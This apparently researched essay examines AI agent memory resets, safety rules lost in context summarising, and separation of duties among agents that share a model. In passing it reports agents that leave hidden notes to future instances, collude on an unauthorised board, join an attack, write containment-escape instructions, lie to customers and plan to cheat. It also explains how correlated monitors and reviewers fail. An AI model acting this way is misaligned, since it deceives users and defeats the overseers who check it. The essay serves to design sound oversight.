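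*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) found similar losses in the configurations of 20 agents in real use. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised them using Claude Code's summarising prompt, 53% of the safety rules survived one round and 10% survived five. If every round had removed the same share, only about 4% would have survived all five, so the rules that survived the first round seem to have been more durable than the rest. These figures count surviving rules, not violations.

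The remedy in both papers is to exempt rules from summarising. Chen's software copied the exact wording of each rule back into the context after every summary. This added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in the main tests. Agents with the copied rule also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule only in its original place. This method works only for rules that someone has stated explicitly enough to copy.

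Chen also found no loss when the rule was in the system message, a block of fixed instructions that the software did not summarise. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from the user during the conversation and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. Clearing the whole context and reloading the rules from a protected file may therefore make an agent safer than letting the software summarise the context. But a full reset deletes any rule that the user mentioned only in conversation.

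Not resetting a long context also has risks. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* describes an experiment with 12 models in which compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth. The models followed instructions to do something much more consistently, perhaps because each time a model obeys one, its output provides another example to follow.

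### What returns after a reset

Testing agents without memory gives an estimate of how much unsafe behavior would remain after a full reset. In the sample that Al-Tawaha and colleagues had checked by hand, the annotator found 21% of answers unsafe when the agents had memory and 10% when they didn't. Clearing the memory would have prevented about half of the unsafe answers to these inputs. The rest came from the incoming message and the dispositions in the model's weights.

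Notes stored outside the cleared memory can also restore the old state. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found a Claude 4 model leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* reports that OpenAI shut down an earlier version of the board on 4 July 2026 and that agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. Leftover notes could explain the quick return, but so could similar dispositions in the later agents.

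Some of METR's evidence fits the possibility, raised earlier, that an agent cares about the success of other instances and so loses little in a reset. METR found agents risking their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the group.

Most notes, however, have an innocent purpose. Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left instructions for escaping the company's internal restrictions, apparently for future versions of itself. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a forum post about the report, points out that agents routinely write notes for their own use after a summary has shortened their context. The instructions were alarming, but writing a note did not prove that the agent meant to help agents on other tasks.

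### Is there evidence of deliberate trust-building?

The failures in the memory experiments look like errors. The tests did not reward an agent for gaining trust and exploiting it later, which is what Sobel's enemy does. To show deliberate trust-building, a study would have to find an agent behaving well because it expected to profit from a later betrayal.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Groups of five agents played six kinds of game for ten rounds. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then acted. After each round, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and they saw those ratings in the next round. In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had already written more than 90% of the broken promises into their private plans, so these models can plan a deception within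 a round.

Over the ten rounds, however, broken promises mostly stayed at the same level or became rarer. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round but only 6% in the second. The rate rose only for GPT-5.2 in a game where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth. But only 4.5% of its broken promises in that game appeared in its plans, so it does not seem to have been following a long-term scheme.

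Agents in other simulations did not seem to wait for trust before lying. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), agents lied to simulated customers about a quarter of the time without being told to deceive, whether or not the customers trusted them. Trust raised the success rate of the lies from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. *LH-Deception* (2025) simulated longer working relationships and found that the models that deceived most ended up with the least trust from their supervisors, the opposite of what an agent skilled at building trust would achieve.

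The most suggestive result comes from *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which questioned GPT-4o agents that were selling goods in a simulated market where ratings were the only check on cheating. All said they would cheat in a final round, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. These answers match the end-of-term effect, followed by the easy change of name that Friedman and Resnick described, but the agents were answering a hypothetical question and were not observed doing either.

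None of these studies found an agent building a good record in order to exploit it later, but they could easily have missed one. The games that Shi and colleagues used had constant stakes, which give a patient deceiver no reason to wait. A better test would raise the stakes towards a final round that the agent knows about, and compare the agent's conduct with that of the same model when the stakes stay small.

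## What resets cost AI agents in capability

An operator who suspects that an agent is behaving well only to exploit its track record later could clear the agent's memory frequently. This would at least disrupt any plan that depends on stored notes, but it would also destroy useful knowledge.

Suppose a programming agent is halfway through moving a company's billing software to a new database when the operator clears its context and its notes. The new instance first has to read the code and run tests to find out which parts are finished. It has also lost lessons from earlier tasks that would help with any company's software, such as reproducing a bug before trying to fix it. And it no longer knows that this company's tax module breaks if anyone changes the date format, or that the head of billing wants changes small enough to review in a few minutes. Some of this knowledge may not be written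 in any file, like what the Chilean loan officers knew about their clients.

If an operator clears only the context, the agent mainly has to recover the state of the task. If the persistent memory is deleted too, the agent also loses the lessons it has learned and its local knowledge. Researchers have estimated these last two losses by comparing agents that keep memory with a memoryless baseline, which is like an agent whose operator deletes everything after each task.

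### Lessons from earlier tasks

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, gave agents a series of tasks and a memory that started empty. After each task, the model judged whether it had succeeded and wrote up to three short lessons from the success or failure. Before the next task, software found the most similar earlier task and added its lessons to the agent's instructions. The researchers tested the agents on WebArena, which has 684 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum, and SWE-Bench-Verified, which has 500 software problems.

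| Tasks and model | Success without memory | Success with memory | Steps per task without memory | Steps per task with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 21.1 | 19.8 |

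With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, writing and judging the lessons used extra tokens, but the agent took fewer steps, so total use rose only from about 50,800 to 53,100 tokens per task. Because the agent also solved more tasks, it used about 13% fewer tokens for each task solved.

A small memory was enough to produce the gain. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, and 44.4% with lessons from four. The lessons didn't have to be very reliable either. The model judged its own success correctly only 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate led to similar results.

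In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email. Their agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, kept a list of short notes and edited them one at a time. Its average score on four measures of success was 42.4% without notes, 56.1% when it took notes as it worked, and 59.5% when it had also taken notes on practice tasks beforehand. The agent never saw the correct answers, but it could see whether its code ran.

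Notes can do harm when the agent gets no feedback on its answers. In a test of labelling items in financial reports, the model got 70.7% right without notes. Adding notes raised this to 76.7% when the model was shown the correct answer after each question, but lowered it to 67.3% when it was not. On a second financial test involving calculations, notes helped even without the answers. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent with a long memory has learned anything useful, especially if nobody tells the agent when it is wrong.

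A bad rewrite of an agent's notes can reduce its accuracy more than deleting them. Zhang and colleagues tested an older method in which the model rewrites its entire memory after every task. At one point on AppWorld, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shrank the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes. On the financial labelling test, rewriting the entire memory also cost $17.70 in tokens, compared with $2.90 for editing individual notes.

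### Knowledge of one place

Some knowledge is useful only in the setting where the agent acquired it. *Is this machine playing?* describes agents that controlled a body on a simulated island with blocks, a rock, a ring and several hills. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 explored the island for 30 hours with no assigned goal. The researchers then gave them four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that ran on the same model but had empty notes.

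Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. Experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's notes, the number of towers it built fell from six to two, but its scores on the other three goals did not change.

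*CoReMem* (2026) tested agents on successive tasks in the same software repository, with each task starting from the code the previous one left. Three models solved an average of 41% more tasks per token with memory than without it.

Other studies of programming found much smaller effects. *VibeMemBench* (2026) contains 111 tasks from 90 repositories, along with records of earlier work on each repository. It includes only tasks where a note distilled from that earlier work had helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Five other models then received the same notes, and each attempted every task four times.

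| Model | Solved without a note | Solved with the note | Input tokens without a note, in millions | Input tokens with the note, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 2.45 | 1.93 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | 4.06 | 3.40 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | 4.03 | 4.00 |

None of the gains in tasks solved is clearly distinguishable from chance, even though the selection of tasks favoured memory. Agents did worse when four existing memory systems had to build and search the memory themselves. In 11 of the 12 combinations of system and model, the agent did no better than the same model without memory, so clearing the memory would usually not have reduced the agent's performance.

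The systems failed mostly because of how they recorded information. The designers examined 231 cases in which memory made the result worse. In 160, the system found relevant history but dropped the useful part or buried it in a raw transcript. On one task, a 334-line record cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successes from four out of four to none, while a one-line record left them at four. Deleting random lines from the long records helped almost as much as deleting lines that looked like misplaced instructions, so length itself seems to have caused much of the harm.

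*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) used a more compact memory that condensed each earlier bug fix into about 270 tokens on how the agent had found, understood and fixed the fault and checked the fix. Over three runs of 99 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 27.6% with this memory and 24.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Token use, weighted by price, fell by 17%, and the average time per task fell from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes. Ordinary summaries and full transcripts did not help, even when the researchers picked out the most relevant one.

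### Why stronger models may lose less

Chen and colleagues also tested their memory methods on four other models, running each setting once. The three weakest of the five models gained 1 to 4 percentage points from the short notes. The two strongest did worse with every kind of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The researchers think notes can guide a model that would otherwise struggle to find the fault, but distract one that would have found it unaided.

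*VibeMemBench* only partly supports this explanation. Good notes did not hurt its strongest models overall. On individual tasks, memory tended to help models that, without it, had failed and hurt those that had succeeded in all four attempts. But some of this pattern would appear even if memory had no effect, because a model that was lucky in four attempts will tend to do worse in the next four, and an unlucky one better.

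If stronger models gain less from stored lessons, resets will reduce their capability less as models improve. This is less likely to hold for facts about a particular company, which no model can work out from general ability. A stronger model may anticipate problems with date formats without a stored lesson, but it still has to find out that the head of billing wants small changes.

Counting solved tasks can also miss some effects of memory. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) compared three memory settings and found that agents solved between 27.7% and 30.4% of tasks in each. But agents rewrote existing code at a rate of 46.7% when they remembered only the interfaces of their earlier code, and 70.7% when they had its full source in context. Some agents therefore left a messier repository for whoever worked on it next.

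There is less evidence about what agents lose when a reset erases their knowledge of individual users. *MemoryBench* (2025) used a language model to simulate users giving feedback on an assistant's work, and found that existing memory systems made poor use of it. Real users may give feedback differently. A system that learned its users' wishes well would lose more in a reset than these systems, which learned little.

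### Restarting in the middle of a task

Long sessions also cause problems. In *Is this machine playing?*, agents on the island became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing, although the software summarised their context whenever it grew too long. The researchers therefore restarted every session each hour. Five minutes before each restart, a message told the agent to update its notes, and the next session began with those notes. They report that this helped, but they ran no controlled comparison with agents left running. The agents also had no assigned task, so agents with one might take longer to become idle.

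An agent can also decide when to restart. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents two extra tools in *Don't Lose the Thread*. One saves the agent's plan and the facts it has confirmed. The other clears the context and restarts with only the instructions, the question and the saved notes. The researchers compared agents with and without these tools on GAIA, a set of 103 questions that take several steps of research, and on the first 150 questions of BrowseComp, a harder test of web research.

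| Model and test | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, BrowseComp | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GAIA | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, GAIA | 34.0% | 36.3% |
| QwQ-32B, GAIA | 26.2% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GAIA | 19.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GAIA | 17.5% | 13.6% |

The smallest model did worse because it often called the extra tools incorrectly. Training helped a lot. After Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on research tasks with the tools, it scored 42.8% on GAIA and used 136,000 input tokens per question, compared with 1,078,000 for the untrained model without the tools. But they did not train an agent without the tools the same way, so some of the improvement probably came from better searching and reasoning.

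Saving notes seems to have mattered more than clearing the context. The trained agent cleared its context 0.21 times per question, down from 4.3 before training. In one BrowseComp example, Claude Sonnet 4 had to follow a chain of clues from a company to a city, a band, a song, an artist and finally a school. With the tools, it saved each link once confirmed and found the school in 36 turns. Without them, it mistook the company for Coca-Cola on its fifth turn and spent more than 30 turns looking for a song that did not exist. Simple reminders may not be enough, however. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found no measurable benefit from reminding a small programming agent of its last finding.

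Failed attempts involved about twice as many resets as successful ones, both before and after training. Zhu and colleagues think this is because struggling agents accumulate more clutter and so reset more often. If so, an operator could treat frequent resets as a warning that the agent needs help.

Clearing the context saves tokens because an agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 40,000 = 820,000 tokens over 40 steps. If it restarts after 20 steps with 2,000 tokens of notes, it reads 210,000 tokens before the restart and 250,000 after it, or 460,000 in total. This saves less money than the token counts suggest, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Zhang and colleagues found that these discounts cut input costs by 83% in a test with GPT-5.1.

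### Choosing the interval

An operator has to weigh the cost of each reset against the harm it prevents. Suppose each reset costs s hours of work and the operator resets the agent after every T hours. The resets then cost s/T hours for each hour worked. Suppose also that a long memory does harm, measured in lost hours of work, and that the expected harm per hour is h times the number of hours since the last reset. It rises from zero to hT, so it averages hT/2. The average loss is

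s/T + hT/2

Resetting more often raises s/T and lowers hT/2. Their total is lowest when a small change in T changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. This happens at s/T² = h/2, so T = √(2s/h). If each reset takes half an hour and h is 0.01, the best interval is √(2 × 0.5/0.01) = 10 hours.

| Hours between resets | Lost to resets | Lost to accumulated harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
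| 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 40 | 1.25% | 20% | 21.25% |

The operator does not need to find the exact interval, because resetting twice or half as often as the ideal raises the loss only from 10% to 12.5%. Better notes reduce the time lost to each reset, which also makes more frequent resets worthwhile. If they cut that time from 30 minutes to 3, the best interval falls to about 3.2 hours and the loss to 3.2%.

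Nobody has measured h, and 0.01 is only an illustration. The experiments in which violations became more common as memory grew do not provide a value for h, because they counted violations per test input, not harm per hour.

The formula also assumes that harm per hour grows linearly. If it never changes, resetting achieves nothing. If an agent works well for four hours and then sits idle, restarting it at the fourth hour is best and loses 12.5%, while waiting until the tenth loses 65%. The formula adds up average losses, so an operator who fears a single ruinous mistake has reason to reset more often than the formula gives.

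Losing useful lessons makes it better to reset less often. Suppose that the work an agent's lessons save each hour grows by g hours for every hour since the last reset, and that a full reset deletes those lessons. The net harm then grows at h − g. If h is 0.01 and g is 0.006, the best interval between resets rises from 10 hours to about 16. If g is larger than h, the operator should not delete the memory. An operator who could delete the harmful material and keep the lessons would avoid this trade-off.

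### Choosing what survives

The island experiment shows what such selection could achieve. One experienced agent had written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers when the researchers erased the note. A full reset would also have erased the agent's knowledge of how to make extra blocks.

But selective deletion can have side effects. Another agent had learned to throw blocks while jumping, which sent them much higher. Without its note on this technique, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point. Given the full hour, though, it got more objects up there than it had with the note, apparently because it went back to carrying them.

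Software can also limit how long an agent sees a memory, instead of deleting it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agent received a detailed record of an earlier fix only after one of its own tests failed. When the software removed the record after one use, the agent solved 27.6% of tasks, compared with 24.9% when the record stayed in context. The difference appeared in all three runs but was not statistically significant.

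If the only aim is to help an agent work better, it is reasonable to let the agent decide what to keep through a reset, since it has the evidence in its context and knows what it still has to do. The tools tested by Zhu and colleagues work this way. The researchers also altered some of the saved facts to see whether agents would notice. Agents often did while the original search results were still in their context, but they never did after a reset, because it had removed those results.

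An agent therefore needs to check a saved fact before the reset, or link it to its source so that a later instance can check it. Zhu and colleagues propose such links as future work. The billing agent could add the name of the failed test to its note "the tax module breaks if the date format changes", and the next instance could run that test again.

If the reset is meant to limit accumulated trust, the agent should not decide alone which notes to keep. An agent with a mistaken belief would keep it as a verified fact, and one with a hidden plan would keep whatever the plan needed. The inspectors at Daiwa made a similar mistake when they checked Iguchi's securities against statements from his own department. Even an accurate note, such as "The reviewer never opens attachments", can be dangerous, because an agent could use it to hide something from the reviewer. Whoever selects the notes therefore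 has to consider both whether they are correct and how an agent could use them.

A person could make that decision for a short list of notes. But the memory that collapsed on AppWorld had grown to more than 18,000 tokens, or roughly 14,000 English words, which few people would read carefully every ten hours. Automated tests could make some of these decisions by running similar tasks with and without a note and keeping the note only if it helps. *VibeMemBench* selected its notes this way, with four attempts under each condition. Such testing takes many runs and would not catch a note that helped the agent finish its tasks by avoiding its reviewer.

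A workable arrangement would let the agent propose which notes to keep, with a source for each fact, but leave approval to others. A person could review notes about people, permissions and checks, and software could review facts that a test can confirm. The operator could move rejected notes to an archive that the agent cannot read. The operator could then restore any that turned out to be useful, and investigators would still have the evidence if the agent had done something wrong.

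## Separation of duties and replacement when agents share a model

An operator separates two duties by letting an agent propose notes and having someone else approve them. This helps only if the approver catches the agent's mistakes. Bank clerks who check each other's work differ in knowledge, habits and temptations, but two AI agents may run on the same weights, and the checker may then make the same mistake as the agent it checks.

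### Rules for dividing a payment

Computer scientists have turned separation of duties into rules that software can enforce. David Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy. In their model, staff can change an account only by running approved programs. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data, and anyone who certifies a program may not run it.

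A fixed list of this kind suits static separation, under which a person who holds one role may never hold the other. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not perform both steps of the same transaction. Sandhu's *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) illustrates it with a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. Each step must be taken by a different person. A clerk can prepare one voucher and issue the cheque for another, but can never issue the cheque for a voucher he prepared.

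In Sandhu's scheme, each voucher carries its own history. Once Tom has prepared a voucher and Dick has approved it, the system lets Harry issue the cheque but not Tom. Each account's record also names the supervisor who opened it, so the system can stop Dick from approving payments to an account he created. Otherwise he could invent a supplier and approve its invoices when a clerk brought them to him. The history stays with the voucher even when the firm replaces a clerk or clears an agent's memory.

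Suppose a firm has four clerks. Under static separation, two always prepare vouchers and two always issue cheques. If two clerks chosen at random fall ill, there is a one-in-three chance that they share a role and payments stop. Under dynamic separation, any two remaining clerks can make payments, but a dishonest supervisor who needs an accomplice at each step has six pairs to choose from instead of four.

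According to Sandhu, Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation would be very difficult to enforce, but Sandhu disagreed. Nash and Poland gave a real commercial example of a dynamic policy. They also described a widely used product that protected financial transactions partly by separating duties, though it didn't meet Clark and Wilson's rules.

These systems only need to compare names, because Tom and Harry are different people. Two AI instances can have different names and credentials but identical weights, and the software would accept them as two clerks. Sandhu argued that if programs make the decisions to prepare, approve and issue, the firm still needs three separate programs, and the same programmer must not be able to modify all three. Three agents running on one model seem to break that rule, since the same training shaped all of them.

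### When both checks fail

Suppose two agents check every invoice, and each wrongly accepts a false one with probability p. The correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on making AI systems reliable by having several agents do the same work, gives the standard definition:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

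Rearranging it gives the chance that a false invoice gets past both agents:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table shows what this means for two agents that each miss 2% of false invoices.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both fail | False invoices accepted, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0024 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0.0053 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 0.0102 | 102 |
| 1 | 0.0200 | 200 |

If two agents each miss 2% of false invoices and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses about 25 times as many as two independent agents would. Once one agent has missed a false invoice, the chance that the other also misses it is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is each agent's miss rate and ρ is the correlation. That chance is 51%, compared with 2% if the agents were independent.

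Adding more copies of the agent barely helps. *The Six Sigma Agent* models a group of agents as sharing a single outcome with probability ρ and failing independently otherwise. If each agent has a probability p = 2% of missing a false invoice, ρ is 0.5, and an invoice gets through only when every agent misses it, then two agents miss 1.02% of false invoices and three miss 1.0004%. Adding agents cannot push the rate below ρp, which is 1% here.

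Eleven agents with a correlation of about 0.99, each wrong 5% of the time, would be hardly better than one, because the paper's formula gives them a failure rate of almost 5%. Yet the paper claims they could still achieve "six sigma" reliability, a standard of about 3.4 failures per million.

### Frauds by several people

People's failures can be correlated because they have colluded. A clerk and a supervisor who plan a theft will both approve the same false voucher, however careful they are with other vouchers. In the ACFE's 2026 survey, the median loss from frauds by three or more people was almost six times that from frauds by lone offenders, although the ranges of losses overlapped a lot. A quarter of lone offenders caused losses of $250,000 or more, and a quarter of the groups of three or more caused losses of $65,000 or less.

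These figures do not prove that collusion causes larger losses, because groups may commit different kinds of fraud. More than half of the corruption cases involved several people, as did more than half of the financial statement frauds. Bribery requires someone to pay and someone to accept, and falsifying a company's accounts may need several managers. The median loss from financial statement fraud was $1 million, compared with $100,000 for the theft or misuse of assets. Groups would therefore show larger losses even if no accomplice had helped anyone get past a control. Investigators may also search harder for accomplices when more money is missing.

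The median loss was $372,000 when the accomplices included customers, $240,000 when they included vendors and $200,000 when they included other employees. Customers do not usually perform any of the duties that a firm divides among its staff, so defeating separation of duties is unlikely to explain why the cases with customers had the highest median loss.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

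AI agents can fail together without colluding. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

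In the second set, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

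These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. They are not values of ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong. Both quantities matter to an operator who compares two agents' answers, because the comparison would reveal a problem if the agents gave different wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure closer to ρ called error consistency:

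k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, k equals ρ. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gave each answer.

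Using the refined measure on 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They also had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%.

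A later paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), gives some idea of how much correlation remains after a change of model. It compared two AI judges trained from the same base model, with only the random seed changed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If those values held for the invoice checkers, two checkers trained from the same base model would both miss about 0.77% of false invoices, and two different models would both miss about 0.51%. Changing the model would remove about a third of the joint failures, whereas making the errors fully independent would remove about 95%.

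Correlations were much higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations measure the size and direction of errors, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for two failed checks. Surprising events may also make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to human forecasters too.

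Models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of providers can overstate a system's diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes that operators without such measurements treat the correlation within a model family as high, and possibly as 1.

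### A fresh instance as a successor

At the Argentine bank, a loan officer's successor could notice problems that the first officer had missed or hidden. A new instance of the same model is a weaker check on its predecessor because it reviews the same files with the same weights.

Suppose an agent misses 2% of false invoices, half because its weights handle one kind of invoice badly and half because of something in its context, such as a misleading email. A fresh instance that has not seen the email will rarely repeat the mistakes caused by context, but it will repeat every mistake caused by the weights. Both instances will therefore miss the same false invoice about 1.01% of the time, a correlation of about 0.5 between their errors. Replacing the instance every day would never reduce this rate below 1%.

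Shared weights also undo some of the benefits of short terms calculated earlier. Using four agents with short terms cut the chance of ruin from 10% to 0.4%, but if the four were copies of one model and were either all honest or all dishonest, the chance would return to 10%. Successors with a one-half chance of discovering an earlier theft kept the expected loss to 15, but if a shared blind spot cut that chance to a quarter, the expected loss would be about 22.

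A human thief who needs an accomplice has to approach someone who may refuse and report the plan, but two instances of the same model with the same harmful disposition could both let a fraudulent payment through without communicating.

A fresh instance starts without its predecessor's reasoning, which might make it a more critical reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and then planted with five errors each. Reviewers gained points for finding planted errors and lost points for false alarms. Opus scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance.

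The fresh reviews also found much the same errors as reviews from the original conversation. On average, a fresh review and one from the original conversation shared 60% of the errors that either had found, while two fresh reviews shared 52%. Fresh Opus reviews shared only 37% to 46% with reviews by the two other models in this comparison. Clearing the conversation therefore had no visible effect on which errors the model noticed. This evidence is weaker than 900 sessions might suggest, because Song could not check the original output behind the Opus reviews.

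### What changing the model gains and costs

In Song's main comparison, two fresh Opus reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85. Some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chance also affected the counts, since single rounds of Opus reviews found from 29 to 56 errors.

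Opus scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (41% to 37%) but lower on the tutorials (25% to 42%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24% overall, below a fresh Opus session. Changing the model can also introduce new false alarms. In 136 cases, a reviewer from another developer wrongly reported that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because its training data did not cover it.

A weak checker can therefore let more errors through than a copy of the main agent, even if its failures are less correlated with the main agent's. For agents with failure rates p and q and a correlation of ρ between their failures, the chance that both fail is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). Suppose the main agent misses 2% of false invoices, and the operator can add either a copy of it with a correlation of 0.5 or a cheaper model that misses 10% with a correlation of 0.24. The share of false invoices that gets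 past both agents is 1.02% with the copy and 1.21% with the cheaper model.

Replacing the main agent's model creates further problems. The old model's track record is weak evidence of how the new one will behave, yet the users' habits and the stored permissions carry over. The operator has to test the new model on the work and should lower its spending limits until it has a record of its own. If the model comes from another company, that company may also have to see confidential files.

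An operator can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping the main agent in place and having a different model review a random sample of its work. This resembles mandatory leave, with the other model as the substitute. The operator could test candidate reviewers on invoices with known errors to see which one catches the most errors that the main agent misses.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

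The calculations so far assume that every agent performs its check. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams often did not. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each programmer. The programmers shared files but could not message one another.

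One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Under the instructions, the software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could meet both goals on the test data. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Even if everyone else was discharged, the average cost would be $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

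Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, software written by teams caught a 59-percentage-point smaller share of sepsis cases than software written by one agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How safe a model was when working alone therefore did not predict how safe a team of its copies would be.

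Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Compared with single agents, Mythos teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem once they knew. Agents tended to stay within their assigned parts, and some said that a failure was another agent's job to fix. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can outweigh the advantage of having more agents. For example, if a lone agent tests the whole system 90% of the time, but each of nine team members independently does so only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one team member tests it is 61%.

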